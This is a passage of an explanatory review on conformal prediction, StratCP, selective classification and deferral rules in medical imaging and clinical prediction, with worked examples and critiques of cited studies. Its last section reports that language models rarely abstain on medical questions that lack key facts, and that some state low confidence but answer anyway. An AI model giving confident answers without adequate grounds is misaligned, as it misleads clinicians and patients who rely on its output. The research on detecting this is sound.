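The best-known statistical guarantee of this kind comes from **conformal prediction**, which turns a model's scores into sets of labels that contain the truth at a chosen average rate. In the split version, developers keep some labelled cases out of training and use them to set a cutoff. These are the calibration cases, although the procedure does not make the model's probabilities any better calibrated. With 99 of them and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

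1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the model gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. If the true label had a probability of 0.97, the case scores 0.03. If it had 0.2, the case scores 0.8.
2. Sort the 99 scores. The cutoff is the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, score every possible label in the same way.
4. Put into the patient's set each label that scores at or below the cutoff.

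This score is the most common choice for classification, according to *Quantifying central canal stenosis prediction uncertainty in SpineNet with conformal prediction*, which applies the method to spinal scans. Suppose the cutoff is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to enter the set. If the model gives a film a 95% probability of being normal, the set is {normal}. If it gives 60% for normal and 40% for abnormal, the set contains both labels.

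The 90% comes from ranking the new patient's score for the true label together with the 99 calibration scores. If the patient is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that we could swap them without changing their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The set contains the true label when the new score takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability is 90/100 (ignoring ties).

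The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A worthless model can also reach 90% **set coverage**, the share of sets that contain the true label, but its sets will be larger. Even a program that ignored the films would reach 90% if it gave every possible label to a random 90% of patients and no label to the rest. A hospital therefore needs to know how large the sets are as well as how often they contain the true label.

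*Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* shows the method working as intended. The system, TRUECAM, sorts lung cancers into two subtypes and abstains when its prediction set contains both. Its sets met their targets on two public collections of tissue slides. At a 95% target, the researchers' preferred model assigned a single subtype to 31% more image tiles than a common alternative did, so the better model gave more usable answers with the same guarantee.

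But when there are only two labels, the average doesn't show which patients the errors affect. A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so every error occurs in a patient whose set has one label or none. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give an extreme example. A system that offers both labels for 90% of patients and a single wrong label for the other 10% meets a 90% target, even though every single-label answer it gives is wrong. They conclude that developers should not use standard conformal prediction to select which cases a system answers.

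### StratCP

Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik designed StratCP to deal with this problem and released it in February 2026. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes the method. StratCP uses a trained model's output to divide patients into two arms, each with its own guarantee. Clinicians may act on the model's prediction for patients in the action arm, while cases in the deferral arm go on to further tests or an expert.

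**The action arm** limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among the patients selected for action. Jin, Moon and Zitnik, in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, trace the selection step to earlier work by Jin and Emmanuel Candès. Suppose the call is that a brain tumour has an IDH gene mutation, and the model scores a new patient at 0.9. The method counts the calibration patients without the mutation who scored at least 0.9. If there are 9 among 999, the new patient's conformal p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. A lower p-value means stronger support for the call.

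Suppose that 100 new patients arrive and 20 of them have p-values of 0.01 or less. If the method selects these 20, the expected number of wrong calls among them is at most 100 × 0.01 = 1. That is at most 5% of the 20, which is within a 5% budget, so they enter the action arm.

The deferral arm gives each remaining patient a conformal set. These patients are harder than average, so a cutoff computed from all calibration cases would produce sets that miss the true label too often. For example, if the sets contain the true label for 95% of 1,000 patients overall and 99% of the easiest 600, they contain it for only 89% of the other 400. To avoid this, StratCP applies the action rule to the calibration cases, keeps those it would have deferred, and computes the cutoff from them alone. The 95% target then applies to the deferred patients specifically.

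A set can also contain labels that make little sense together. StratCP can use a map of related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease, to choose which labels to add next. The doctor then gets a shortlist of diagnoses that share a follow-up plan, and the set coverage guarantee still holds.

The researchers tested the method on eye images and on brain tumour slides, with a 5% error budget:

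- For IDH-mutant calls, the error share among selected patients was 0.046. Standard conformal selection, which acts whenever a set has one label, had an error share of 0.096, nearly twice the budget.
- For 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients with an error share of 0.048. The standard method selected 97.5 with an error share of 0.040.
- For patients whom the model expected to survive at least 18 months with a diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumour, 95.4% of StratCP's selections were correct. Acting on the model's top label was correct for 77.7%.

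The IDH result is what we would expect from the problem with two labels. If half of the patients get a single label, a 5% miss rate over all patients becomes 10% among that half. StratCP avoids this by setting its budget directly on the selected group.

The eye result is less clear-cut than it looks, because the standard method also stayed within the 5% error limit. StratCP acted on about 22 more patients and made roughly 1.8 more wrong calls, an error rate of around 8% among the additional patients. The limit allows this because it applies to the average, and the error rate among the easier patients was below 5%. Whether acting on the additional patients is beneficial depends on how harmful a wrong call is and what would have happened to them after deferral.

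Jin and colleagues say StratCP offers "per-patient error control", but that description is too strong because the method limits only the expected share of errors. They also estimate that skipping confirmatory tests would save $1,650 and 8.7 laboratory days for each patient with the most common kind of glioblastoma, and $12.5 million a year across the United States. Those savings assume that doctors would accept a diagnosis from the ordinary stained slide without the molecular test. The researchers still list prospective trials as future work. *Act or Defer*, a follow-up, extends the method to models trained on health records.

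### An unlucky calibration

The 90% in conformal prediction is an average over both patients and the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. A hospital normally calibrates once and uses the same cutoff for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how much this matters. They trained a model to recognise nine tissue types in colon images, calibrated it many times on small samples with a 90% target, and measured each calibration's set coverage on other images. With 10 calibration cases, 19% of calibrations had set coverage below 85%.

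Theory gives almost the same figure. With 10 cases, the rank of the cutoff is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, rounded up to 10, so the cutoff is the largest of the ten scores. Set coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores land in the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Average set coverage is still 10/11, or 91%, so the published guarantee is true even though about one hospital in five would get coverage below 85%.

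The problem shrinks quickly with more cases. By the same theory, the chance of falling below 85% is about 6% with 99 cases and 1.5% with 200. In Kladny and colleagues' experiment, the shortfall had disappeared at 200 cases.

A hospital with few cases can also choose a stricter cutoff. If it takes the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th, it can be over 95% confident that the sets from its own calibration will have at least 90% coverage, but the sets will be larger. Kladny and colleagues say that this kind of guarantee is informative only with very large samples. That seems too pessimistic if the hospital can tolerate larger sets, but it is fair if the hospital insists on the usual cutoff.

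The criticism does not generally apply to risk-controlled thresholds, as Kladny and colleagues acknowledge, because the binomial bound already allows for an unlucky sample. StratCP's false discovery rate, however, is another average over calibrations. It also counts the error share as zero when the method selects nobody, so the average can exceed 5% among the batches in which it selects someone.

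### Who falls below the average

Overall set coverage could be 90% even if coverage were zero for a group that makes up a tenth of patients. Real differences are smaller but tend to go in an unhelpful direction. Mehrtens and colleagues applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall set coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles (nevi) and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

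The same happened to high-risk patients in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts the progress of Alzheimer's disease from a single visit. Its method produces ranges for future test results and brain measurements instead of sets of labels. Averaged over all patients, the ranges contained the true values as often as promised, but in groups with high genetic risk or more advanced disease they did so 6.1 percentage points less often than promised (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Groups defined by age, sex, education or race had no average shortfall, partly because shortfalls in some of them cancelled out surpluses in others.

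The paper's main result is that ranges fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 audits (84%), counting an audit as a failure if either of two standard methods fell short. With one cutoff for the whole population, which is what most people mean by conformal prediction, the failure rate was still 44%, even though the method's overall guarantee held throughout.

Calibrating each group separately, an obvious remedy, did worse, with shortfalls in 71% of the high-risk groups. Zhong and colleagues distinguish two causes. Some groups have unusually large forecasting errors, so a common cutoff is too tight for them however much data the developers collect. A separate cutoff fixes that, but the group may have too few patients to support it. A 95% target requires at least 19 calibration cases per group. With five, even using the largest score as the cutoff gives average coverage of only 5/6, or 83%.

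The study's own fix combines separate cutoffs for each group with data reuse, in which each patient helps calibrate models that did not train on that patient. Reusing data raised the typical group's calibration visits from about 17 to 78. The fix also never lets a group's cutoff fall below the one for the whole population. With these changes, 91% of the high-risk groups reached their target. The ranges became about twice as wide for patients whose symptoms had reached the level of mild dementia or worse, and a few groups still missed their target, such as carriers of a high-risk gene variant with symptoms at that level. Reusing data in this way guarantees only about 80% coverage when the target is 90%, so the proof is weaker than the results.

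Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) looked for groups in the data instead of naming them beforehand. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, they found that several existing methods protect the worst-off group only by giving many patients much larger prediction sets. Their alternative borrows calibration data from patients on whom the model makes similar errors. It narrowed the gaps between groups while keeping the sets about as small as, or smaller than, other methods' sets, and it does not require a patient's race or sex. For any finite sample, its guarantee still holds only on average over all patients.

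Mathematicians have shown that, without further assumptions, developers can't keep narrowing the groups until the guarantee applies to each patient. No calibration set contains enough patients with exactly the same features as the next one, and without an assumption about how similar patients relate to each other, the others provide no evidence about that patient. A method that promised 90% for every individual would have to return sets too large to be useful. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) acknowledges that such guarantees are impossible even for groups, but its next section claims that its framework ensures that the 90% probability "applies to every patient".

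### When the patients change

In all of these results, the new patients and the calibration patients come from the same source. Mehrtens and colleagues also trained a tumour detector on tissue slides from three clinics and tested it on slides from two others. Set coverage fell below the target, but recovered when they recalibrated on 1,000 images from the new clinics.

A change in the mix of diseases can have the same effect, even if the equipment is identical. Suppose the sets include the correct diagnosis for 95% of moles and 70% of melanomas. In a clinic where a fifth of the lesions are melanomas, they include it for 90% of lesions overall. In a specialist clinic where half are melanomas, the same model's figure falls to 82.5%, and nothing in its output would show the drop.

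*Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) tested a related method, which limits the expected share of blood vessels that software misses when tracing them in photographs of the retina. Across three public databases with different cameras and populations, the exchangeability assumption failed and the limit stopped holding without warning.

An experiment outside medicine gives a better idea of how often limits on selective risk fail for this reason. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) simulated six groups of cases with different error rates. They used the binomial bound to set thresholds with at most a 10% chance of exceeding the error limit. When calibration and test cases came from the same mix of groups, the thresholds exceeded the limit in at most 1% of runs. When the test cases came from groups absent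 from calibration, they exceeded it in 11% to 30% of runs, depending on the limit. Both tests used the same bound and differed only in how Zhou and Wang divided the data.

Their tests on AI-generated images show where such failures come from. The detector was much worse at recognising images from some generators than from others. With a 20% budget, the threshold never failed when the new data included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three. At a hospital whose new patients include the hard cases, the threshold will fail repeatedly, rather than having a small chance of failing each month.

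Zhou and Wang tried setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. At a 10% budget, this cut failures from 27% of runs to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%, so the system abstained on almost everything. The method also gives no formal guarantee for unseen groups.

Recalibration is the more practical answer. It requires new labelled cases from each site, with a separate set for each group the hospital wants to protect, and these may be impossible to collect for rare diseases. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that developers with that much new data might do better to use it to improve the model. The hospital must also notice when its patient population has changed, because the conformal procedure does not check for that.

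### What the guarantees support

If its assumptions hold, a vendor can defend the following statements:

- **Conformal prediction:** "Our sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, averaged over patients and over the calibrations we might have run."
- **StratCP:** "On average, at most 5% of the calls we select for action are wrong. Among the patients we defer, the sets contain the true label at least 95% of the time on average."
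- **A risk-controlled threshold:** "We are 95% confident that fewer than 5% of our answers are wrong in the population that supplied our calibration cases."

These are useful to know, and an untested confidence score can't provide any of them. Zhou and Wang tested thresholds chosen only because past errors were within a 5% budget. Those thresholds went over the budget in 49% to 73% of simulated trials. A limit that allows for chance is therefore a better basis for choosing between two products or deciding how many answers to double-check.

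None of these error limits measures the safety of care, even at a hospital where every assumption holds. They restrict the rate of wrong labels, so fifty missed cancers in 1,000 answers meet a 5% limit just as fifty false alarms do. Separate limits for missed cancers and false alarms, like Rava and Gang's, would still measure errors rather than harm, which varies from one missed tumour to another. Some would have made no difference to the patient, while others would have been curable that month but not the next.

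The statements also cover only the model's output. When a deferred patient's set contains two kinds of tumour, someone still has to choose between them, and the 95% figure holds even if that person chooses badly or the case waits six weeks in a queue. A selected patient with a correct IDH call may still get the wrong treatment. To claim that patients are safe, a hospital would need evidence about what clinicians do with the answers, the sets and the deferred cases, and about what happens to the patients.

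## Does a model's uncertainty single out its own errors?

A confidence threshold prevents errors only if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The strength of this tendency depends on how developers compute confidence, how common the disease is and which patients the model is used on.

### Common uncertainty scores

Most systems use one of five kinds of score:

- **Top probability** is the probability that the model gives to its chosen label.
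- **Entropy** measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain.
- **Ensembles** are several models that developers train separately for the same task. The score is the entropy of their average probability, or the amount by which they disagree.
- **Monte Carlo dropout** imitates an ensemble with a single network. It switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the same case many times and measures how much the outputs vary.
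- **Distance from the training data** measures how far a case lies from those the model learned from, usually in the network's internal representation of them.

With two labels, top probability and entropy always rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, because both depend only on how far the predicted probability of either label is from 50%. The rankings can differ when there are more labels. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same top value as 50%, 25% and 25%, but a lower entropy.

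Ensembles and dropout take more computing time, and the benefit can be small. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared them with a single language model that used hospital notes to predict outcomes such as death within 30 days. For that outcome, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 0.024 for the single model, 0.020 for an ensemble and 0.024 for dropout. The paper's own method reduced it to 0.009. This method penalises confident errors during training and pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the death rate among the most similar training patients. Some of the improvement may come from the model making fewer errors rather than from better ranking, because either one shrinks the area.

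Distance scores suit cases that are rare in the training data but are less useful when conditions have changed since training, a distinction Doku (2026) draws in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*. A hospital may have thousands of old X-rays similar to a new one, but they are a poor guide if the hospital has since changed how it treats the disease. In Doku's test on film ratings, a score based on the number of past observations did no better than random abstention once tastes had shifted. Ensemble disagreement did better but did not fully solve the problem.

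### Why ranking matters more than accuracy

The invented model from earlier made 80 errors in 1,000 cases, and deferring its 300 least confident cases left 20 errors among 700 answers. Suppose a competing model makes 100 errors on the same cases, but 90 of them are among its 300 least confident. Its selective risk at 70% coverage is 10/700, or 1.4%, half that of the first model. A hospital that planned to defer 30% of cases but compared the models on overall accuracy would buy the first model, which makes more errors on the cases it answers.

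Doku gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never makes the remaining answers less accurate. The answers in any band of confidence must be no more accurate on average than all the answers above that band. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time when its confidence is between 90% and 95%, but only 94% of the time above that. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would then discard the better answers. A hospital can check for such bands on labelled cases before using the model.

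A model's average accuracy still limits how accurate it can be on the cases it accepts. If it is right on a share *a* of all cases, a perfect ranking would give no errors at any coverage up to *a*, and an accuracy of *a* divided by the coverage beyond that. A 92% accurate model can therefore reach at most 96.8% accuracy at 95% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the difference between this limit and the model's actual accuracy at the same coverage the selective-classification gap. At 70% coverage, the gap is 2.9 percentage points for the first invented model and 1.4 for its competitor.

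### Rescaling the scores

The most common way to recalibrate a neural network is temperature scaling. Developers divide the network's raw scores by a number T, fitted on labelled cases, before turning them into probabilities. With two labels and T = 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%, and 90% becomes 68%. The ranking of cases by confidence stays the same, so a hospital that defers the least confident 30% of cases defers the same patients as before. If it defers everyone whose confidence score is below a fixed threshold of 95%, it will now defer many more.

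With three or more labels, temperature scaling can reorder some cases, but Rabanser and Papernot argue that the effect is limited. In their test on photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap most. Histogram binning can make ranking worse because it gives every case within a band the same score, so the choice of which to defer within the band is effectively random.

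Some kinds of recalibration change which patients the system defers, even though they keep patients in the same order of risk. Suppose a model gives Anna a 70% risk of disease and Ben 35%. It answers "disease" for Anna with 70% confidence and "no disease" for Ben with 65% confidence, so it would defer Ben first. If recalibration lowers the risks to 45% and 20%, both answers become "no disease", with confidences of 55% and 80%, and it would defer Anna first. Anna's predicted risk is still higher than Ben's, so the AUC doesn't change. With two labels, temperature scaling cannot change the order of deferral because it leaves a 50% risk at 50%.

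### Five sources of shortfall

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources, each of which can arise in medicine:

- **Irreducible noise.** Some images do not settle the answer. Experts often disagree about whether the bowel lining is normal or mildly inflamed, so no model can match the label every time.
- **Approximation error.** The model may be too simple for the task. A score that adds fixed points for each vital sign cannot learn that a normal heart rate is less reassuring in a bleeding patient who takes beta blockers.
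- **Ranking error.** The model's confidence may put cases in the wrong order. A liver-tumour model described below was often most confident on scans where it missed the tumour completely.
- **Statistical noise.** The test may be too small. In a study of throat images from 73 patients, the model made no errors on the most confident quarter. That is about 18 patients, so the true error rate could still be as high as 15%.
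- **Imperfect training and distribution shift.** Developers may stop training too early, or the model may meet different patients. When Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from another hospital system, its accuracy fell further below the ceiling.

The remedies differ too. A second expert label reduces noise, a larger network reduces approximation error, and an ensemble can improve the ranking. More test cases reduce statistical uncertainty, and training the model for the new hospital's patients reduces the effect of shift.

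Rabanser and Papernot prove that the five terms together put an upper limit on the gap, but the list is more useful as a checklist than as an exact breakdown of the gap. The terms overlap, since a larger network often improves both accuracy and ranking. Rabanser and Papernot's definition also makes the approximation term large when a model correctly and confidently answers "healthy", so the limit can be far above the real gap. They weight every error equally, whether it is a missed cancer or a false alarm.

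### Endoscopy: a more accurate quarter

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral on 6,746 images of the digestive tract. An ensemble of five networks had to separate abnormal findings, such as polyps and inflammation, from normal anatomy. With a random split into training and test sets, the AUC was 0.994. When the ensemble was trained on the 837 images with the most common resolution and tested on the other 5,909, the AUC fell to 0.723, partly because the training set was so small.

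In this harder test, deferring the 75% of images with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 0.683 to 0.852. Among the images the model answered, specificity reached 0.985 but sensitivity was only 0.611, so it missed about two in five of the abnormal ones. Sensitivity was even lower at full coverage, reported as 0.461 in one place in the paper and 0.417 in another.

The published rates imply that the system answered about 1,480 images and got around 220 wrong. More than 200 of those errors were abnormal images that it called normal, and only about 14 were false alarms. Roughly 18% of its "normal" answers were wrong, even though they came from the quarter of images on which it was most confident. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases", which is hard to accept at that error rate. Someone would also have to read the other 4,400 images,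 on which the system abstained.

The entropy score was better than chance but not strong. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The reported p-value for this difference is 7 × 10⁻⁷⁷, but with nearly 6,000 images even a modest difference produces a tiny p-value. The ensemble's entropy did only slightly better than a single network's top probability, with an average accuracy across coverage levels of 0.786 against 0.779.

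As the theory predicts, temperature scaling with T at about 3 cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 17 percentage points to 4 but left the AUC at about 0.72.

### Liver tumours: deferring the small ones

Deferral can also work by finding a type of case that the model handles badly. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models*, trained three models to outline tumours on CT scans. The training scans came from 103 patients whose tumours were mostly large, with a median volume of 108.5 mL. They tested the models on other datasets. In the larger one, almost a third of the 118 patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 2% in training.

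Kutlu and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the model's outline matches the expert's perfectly and 0 when the two do not overlap. Without deferral, the best model averaged 0.366 and missed the tumour completely in 28.8% of patients. When it deferred the 30% of cases it was least confident about, the average rose to 0.516 and complete misses fell to 7.2%. When it deferred half, the average was 0.627 and there were no complete misses.

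The 35 patients deferred at 70% coverage had a median tumour volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL for those who remained. The model had marked no tumour in 22 of the 35. Deferring only those 22 would have raised the average Dice score to 0.450, achieving more than half of the gain from deferring all 35. Confidence still reflected more than size, since it tracked accuracy more closely than the predicted tumour volume did.

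Sending small tumours to a radiologist is sensible, but it was easier in this test than it would be in a hospital. Every patient in the test had a liver tumour, so an empty outline was always an error. Many patients who have a liver scan have no tumour, and for them an empty outline is correct. A system that deferred every empty outline would also send radiologists all the patients without tumours.

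Confidence was a poor guide to errors in another of the three models, a transformer. On scans where it missed the tumour completely, its highest probability anywhere on the scan averaged about 98%. The equivalent figure for the other two models was 41% to 46%. Deferring half of the patients raised the transformer's average Dice score to only 0.392. Its threshold also did not transfer between datasets. A threshold that gave 70% coverage on the smaller external dataset gave 41% on the larger one, so a hospital that copied it would have deferred about twice the share of scans it planned to.

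### Intensive care: a fall in selective AUC

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) report that deferral often made performance worse. They trained models to recognise 25 conditions, including stroke, pneumonia and shock, in intensive-care patients, using records and chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Some models used only one kind of data, and three combined both. For each condition, the system first deferred the patients whose predictions were most uncertain, as measured by entropy.

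They compared the ordinary AUC (AUROC in the paper) with a selective AUC, which summarises the AUC among the remaining patients as the system defers more and more of them. If deferral removed the patients whom the model found hardest to classify, one would expect the selective AUC to be higher. It was lower for every model trained in the standard way:

| Model | AUC | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|
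| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MeTra (both) | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| DrFuse (both) | 0.726 | 0.677 |
| MedFuse (both) | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with reweighting | 0.742 | 0.764 |

The paper's results do not support its claim that combining the two kinds of data substantially degrades selective prediction. MedFuse had a higher selective AUC than either single-source model, and the fall was larger for the model that used records alone. Temperature scaling left MedFuse's selective AUC at 0.705.

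### How much of the fall is case mix?

Deferral changes which patients remain, and this alone can lower the AUC. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model assesses 1,000 patients for a condition that 82 of them have. It gives a 40% risk to 100 patients, of whom 40 have the condition. It gives 10% to 300 patients, of whom 30 have it, and 2% to 600 patients, of whom 12 have it. No risk is above 50%, so the model predicts "no" for everyone. Entropy rises as the risk approaches 50%, so the system defers the 100 patients at 40% first and the 300 at 10% next.

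| Patients deferred | Patients answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% | 0.81 |
| The 100 at 40% | 900 | 42 | 4.7% | 0.70 |
| The 400 at 40% or 10% | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| Only the 300 at 10% | 700 | 52 | 7.4% | 0.84 |

In the first three rows, selective risk falls by three quarters while the AUC drops to the level of random guessing. Deferral removes the patients whom the model was best at identifying as high-risk, and the model does not distinguish among those who remain. In the last row, deferring the patients at 10% instead raises the AUC but hardly reduces the error rate.

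Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, worked out which cases a system can drop to be sure of raising the AUC. These cases lie in a band of scores whose position depends on the model's AUC and on how common the condition is. In the invented example, the band falls among the patients with scores of 10%, whereas an entropy rule drops cases nearest 50% first, whatever the condition.

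The intensive-care results are similar. MedFuse's selective AUC was higher than its ordinary AUC for all eight conditions that affected more than a quarter of the training patients, but lower for 15 of the 17 rarer ones. For acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly stroke), which 8% of patients had, the ordinary AUC was 0.856 and the selective AUC was 0.560. For high blood pressure without complications, which 44% had, the figures were 0.676 and 0.714. Conduction disorders of the heart were one of the two exceptions among the rarer conditions, perhaps because pacemakers are easy to see on an X-ray and let the model confidently predict the condition in some patients.

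Lechuga López and colleagues blame class-dependent miscalibration instead. MedFuse's average calibration error was 2 percentage points across all patients, but 49 points among patients with the condition and 9 among those without it. They also found that conditions with a larger calibration error among affected patients had a lower selective AUC.

A perfectly calibrated model would also do badly on this measure, because the measure groups patients by the true answer, which is unknown at prediction time. If ten patients each have a 10% risk and one of them is ill, a prediction of 10% is correct for all ten, but the measure counts it as 90 points too low for the ill patient. The invented model's error by this measure is 77 points among the 82 patients with the condition and 7 among the others. Large errors among affected patients are expected when a condition is rare and hard to recognise.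 Rarity also lowers the selective AUC, so the correlation between these errors and a low selective AUC does not show that miscalibration is the cause.

The partial repair fits the same explanation. Reweighting gives patients with a rare condition more influence during training, which tends to raise the predicted risks. It increased MedFuse's selective AUC from 0.705 to 0.764 but barely changed the ordinary AUC, so the model was not much better at ranking patients by risk. More high-risk patients probably received predictions well above 50% and so were not deferred, like Anna before recalibration. Overall calibration got worse, with the average error rising from 2 to 5 points. Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains across all three combined models as small and rarely statistically significant.

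Case mix could therefore explain much, perhaps most, of the fall. Selective risk at each coverage level would settle the question, but the study evaluated deferral with selective AUC and a related precision-based measure, neither of which is an error rate.

The study still points to a danger for a hospital that wants to find rare conditions. In the invented example, deferring 100 patients nearly halves the error rate, but 42 of the 82 people with the condition still get a confident "no". An entropy rule treats a missed stroke and a false alarm as equally bad. With the unequal penalties used earlier, the system defers anyone with a risk between 1% and 80%. It would defer all 1,000 patients here, which fairly reflects how little this model could safely decide alone.

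### When deferral widens the gap between groups

A score can work well on average and still fail for a particular group of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this on five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays that they used to train a model to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead of fluid. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no device, for whom the answer matters most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

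Deferral may not catch these errors, because the model is confident that there is no fluid when there is no tube. Suppose 100 patients have fluid and no tube, and the model is right about only 45 of them. If its 40 least confident answers include 25 right and 15 wrong, deferring them leaves 60 answers, of which 20 are right. Accuracy in this group falls from 45% to 33%, even if it rises for patients overall.

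Jones and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, raising the confidence threshold improves a model's accuracy on a group if the model is right about that group more than half the time, and worsens it if the model is right less than half the time. They assume that the group's confidence scores, with scores for wrong answers counted as negative, have a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve.

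Deferral raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the worst-off group's accuracy often rose only slightly or fell. On celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell steadily as the system deferred more cases. On the chest X-rays, it rose at first and then fell. On a language task, deferring half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

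To check whether the score was responsible, Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but deferred without regard to group. The worst-off group would have done better under the hypothetical system, both on the X-rays and on other data. Using Monte Carlo dropout instead of top probability as the score gave similar results.

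Changing the training worked better than changing the score. Jones and colleagues retrained the models to minimise error in the worst-performing group, which made accuracy at full coverage much more equal across groups. Deferral then improved accuracy in every group, although a small disadvantage remained on the chest X-rays. The method requires developers to know the groups and label them in the training data, so they must first notice that, for example, chest tubes are a problem.

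Later medical studies found similar unevenness between diseases and types of patient. As described earlier, the prediction sets from conformal methods can contain the correct answer too rarely for high-risk patients. Lechuga López and colleagues also tried group-aware priors, a newer training method meant to protect small groups. It raised MedFuse's selective AUC from 0.705 to 0.729, a smaller gain than reweighting produced, but it also increased the average calibration error from 2 points to 8.

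A system could be equally accurate for two groups on the cases it answers and still defer one group's X-rays twice as often. Those patients would then wait longer wherever radiologists have a backlog. Jones and colleagues measured how coverage differed between groups but left the fairness of those differences to future work.

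## Can language models tell when to withhold a medical answer?

An image classifier gives a probability to each label on a fixed list, so a deferral rule has a number to work with. A language model writes text, and the same diagnosis can appear as "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" or a paragraph that mentions both. Developers therefore use other signals that an answer may be wrong:

- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes alongside its answer, such as "90% sure".
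- **Token probability** is the probability that the model gave to the words or word fragments (tokens) of its answer as it generated them.
- **Agreement** is how often the model reaches the same answer when it runs several times on one case.
- **Evidence sufficiency** is an estimate of whether the patient's record contains enough information to support a diagnosis.

Token probability looks most like a classifier's score, but it depends on wording as well as medical content. If a model always diagnoses a heart attack but writes "heart attack" half the time and "myocardial infarction" the other half, each term gets a probability of only 50%. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) avoids this by training a model to score a list of options instead of writing its answer. The mismatch between the model's probabilities and its accuracy fell by a factor of 9 to 126 in three of four kinds of task, while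 accuracy stayed similar. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring options, because the new version also had more detailed training labels than the version it was compared with.

In *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults*, an early test on hospital records, Socrates, Wright and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o review 626 medications taken by 92 emergency patients and suggest which to stop. Letting the model abstain when either stated confidence or agreement was low improved its suggestions only marginally. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of uncertainty signals varies with the clinical specialty and the type of question.

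*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may also state low confidence and answer anyway, because its training favours responsiveness. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether a model abstains when it should and whether an outside rule could use the model's confidence to decide when to abstain.

### Exam questions with something missing

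*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half from medical licensing exams and half from a commercial question bank. Each question had four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most informative fact, and one with both changes. The models ranged from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

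They measured uncertainty by the size of each model's conformal sets. Adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets much more than removing the key fact did. Some of that increase may come from the longer list of options, since an extra option takes probability from the others. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to abstention.

Human reviewers then checked a small sample of answers from Qwen models. They judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. The models abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13%), and on 2 of the 11 that a clinician could reasonably have answered. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the models rarely abstain unnecessarily, because 5 of their 7 abstentions (71%) were appropriate. But abstention was appropriate for 78% of the questions, so random abstentions would have been appropriate about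 as often. The prompt may also have made abstention less likely, because it stated that one option was correct and instructed the models to make their best effort to select it.

In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from exam questions and offered "I abstain" as a choice with clinical consequences. The models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question.

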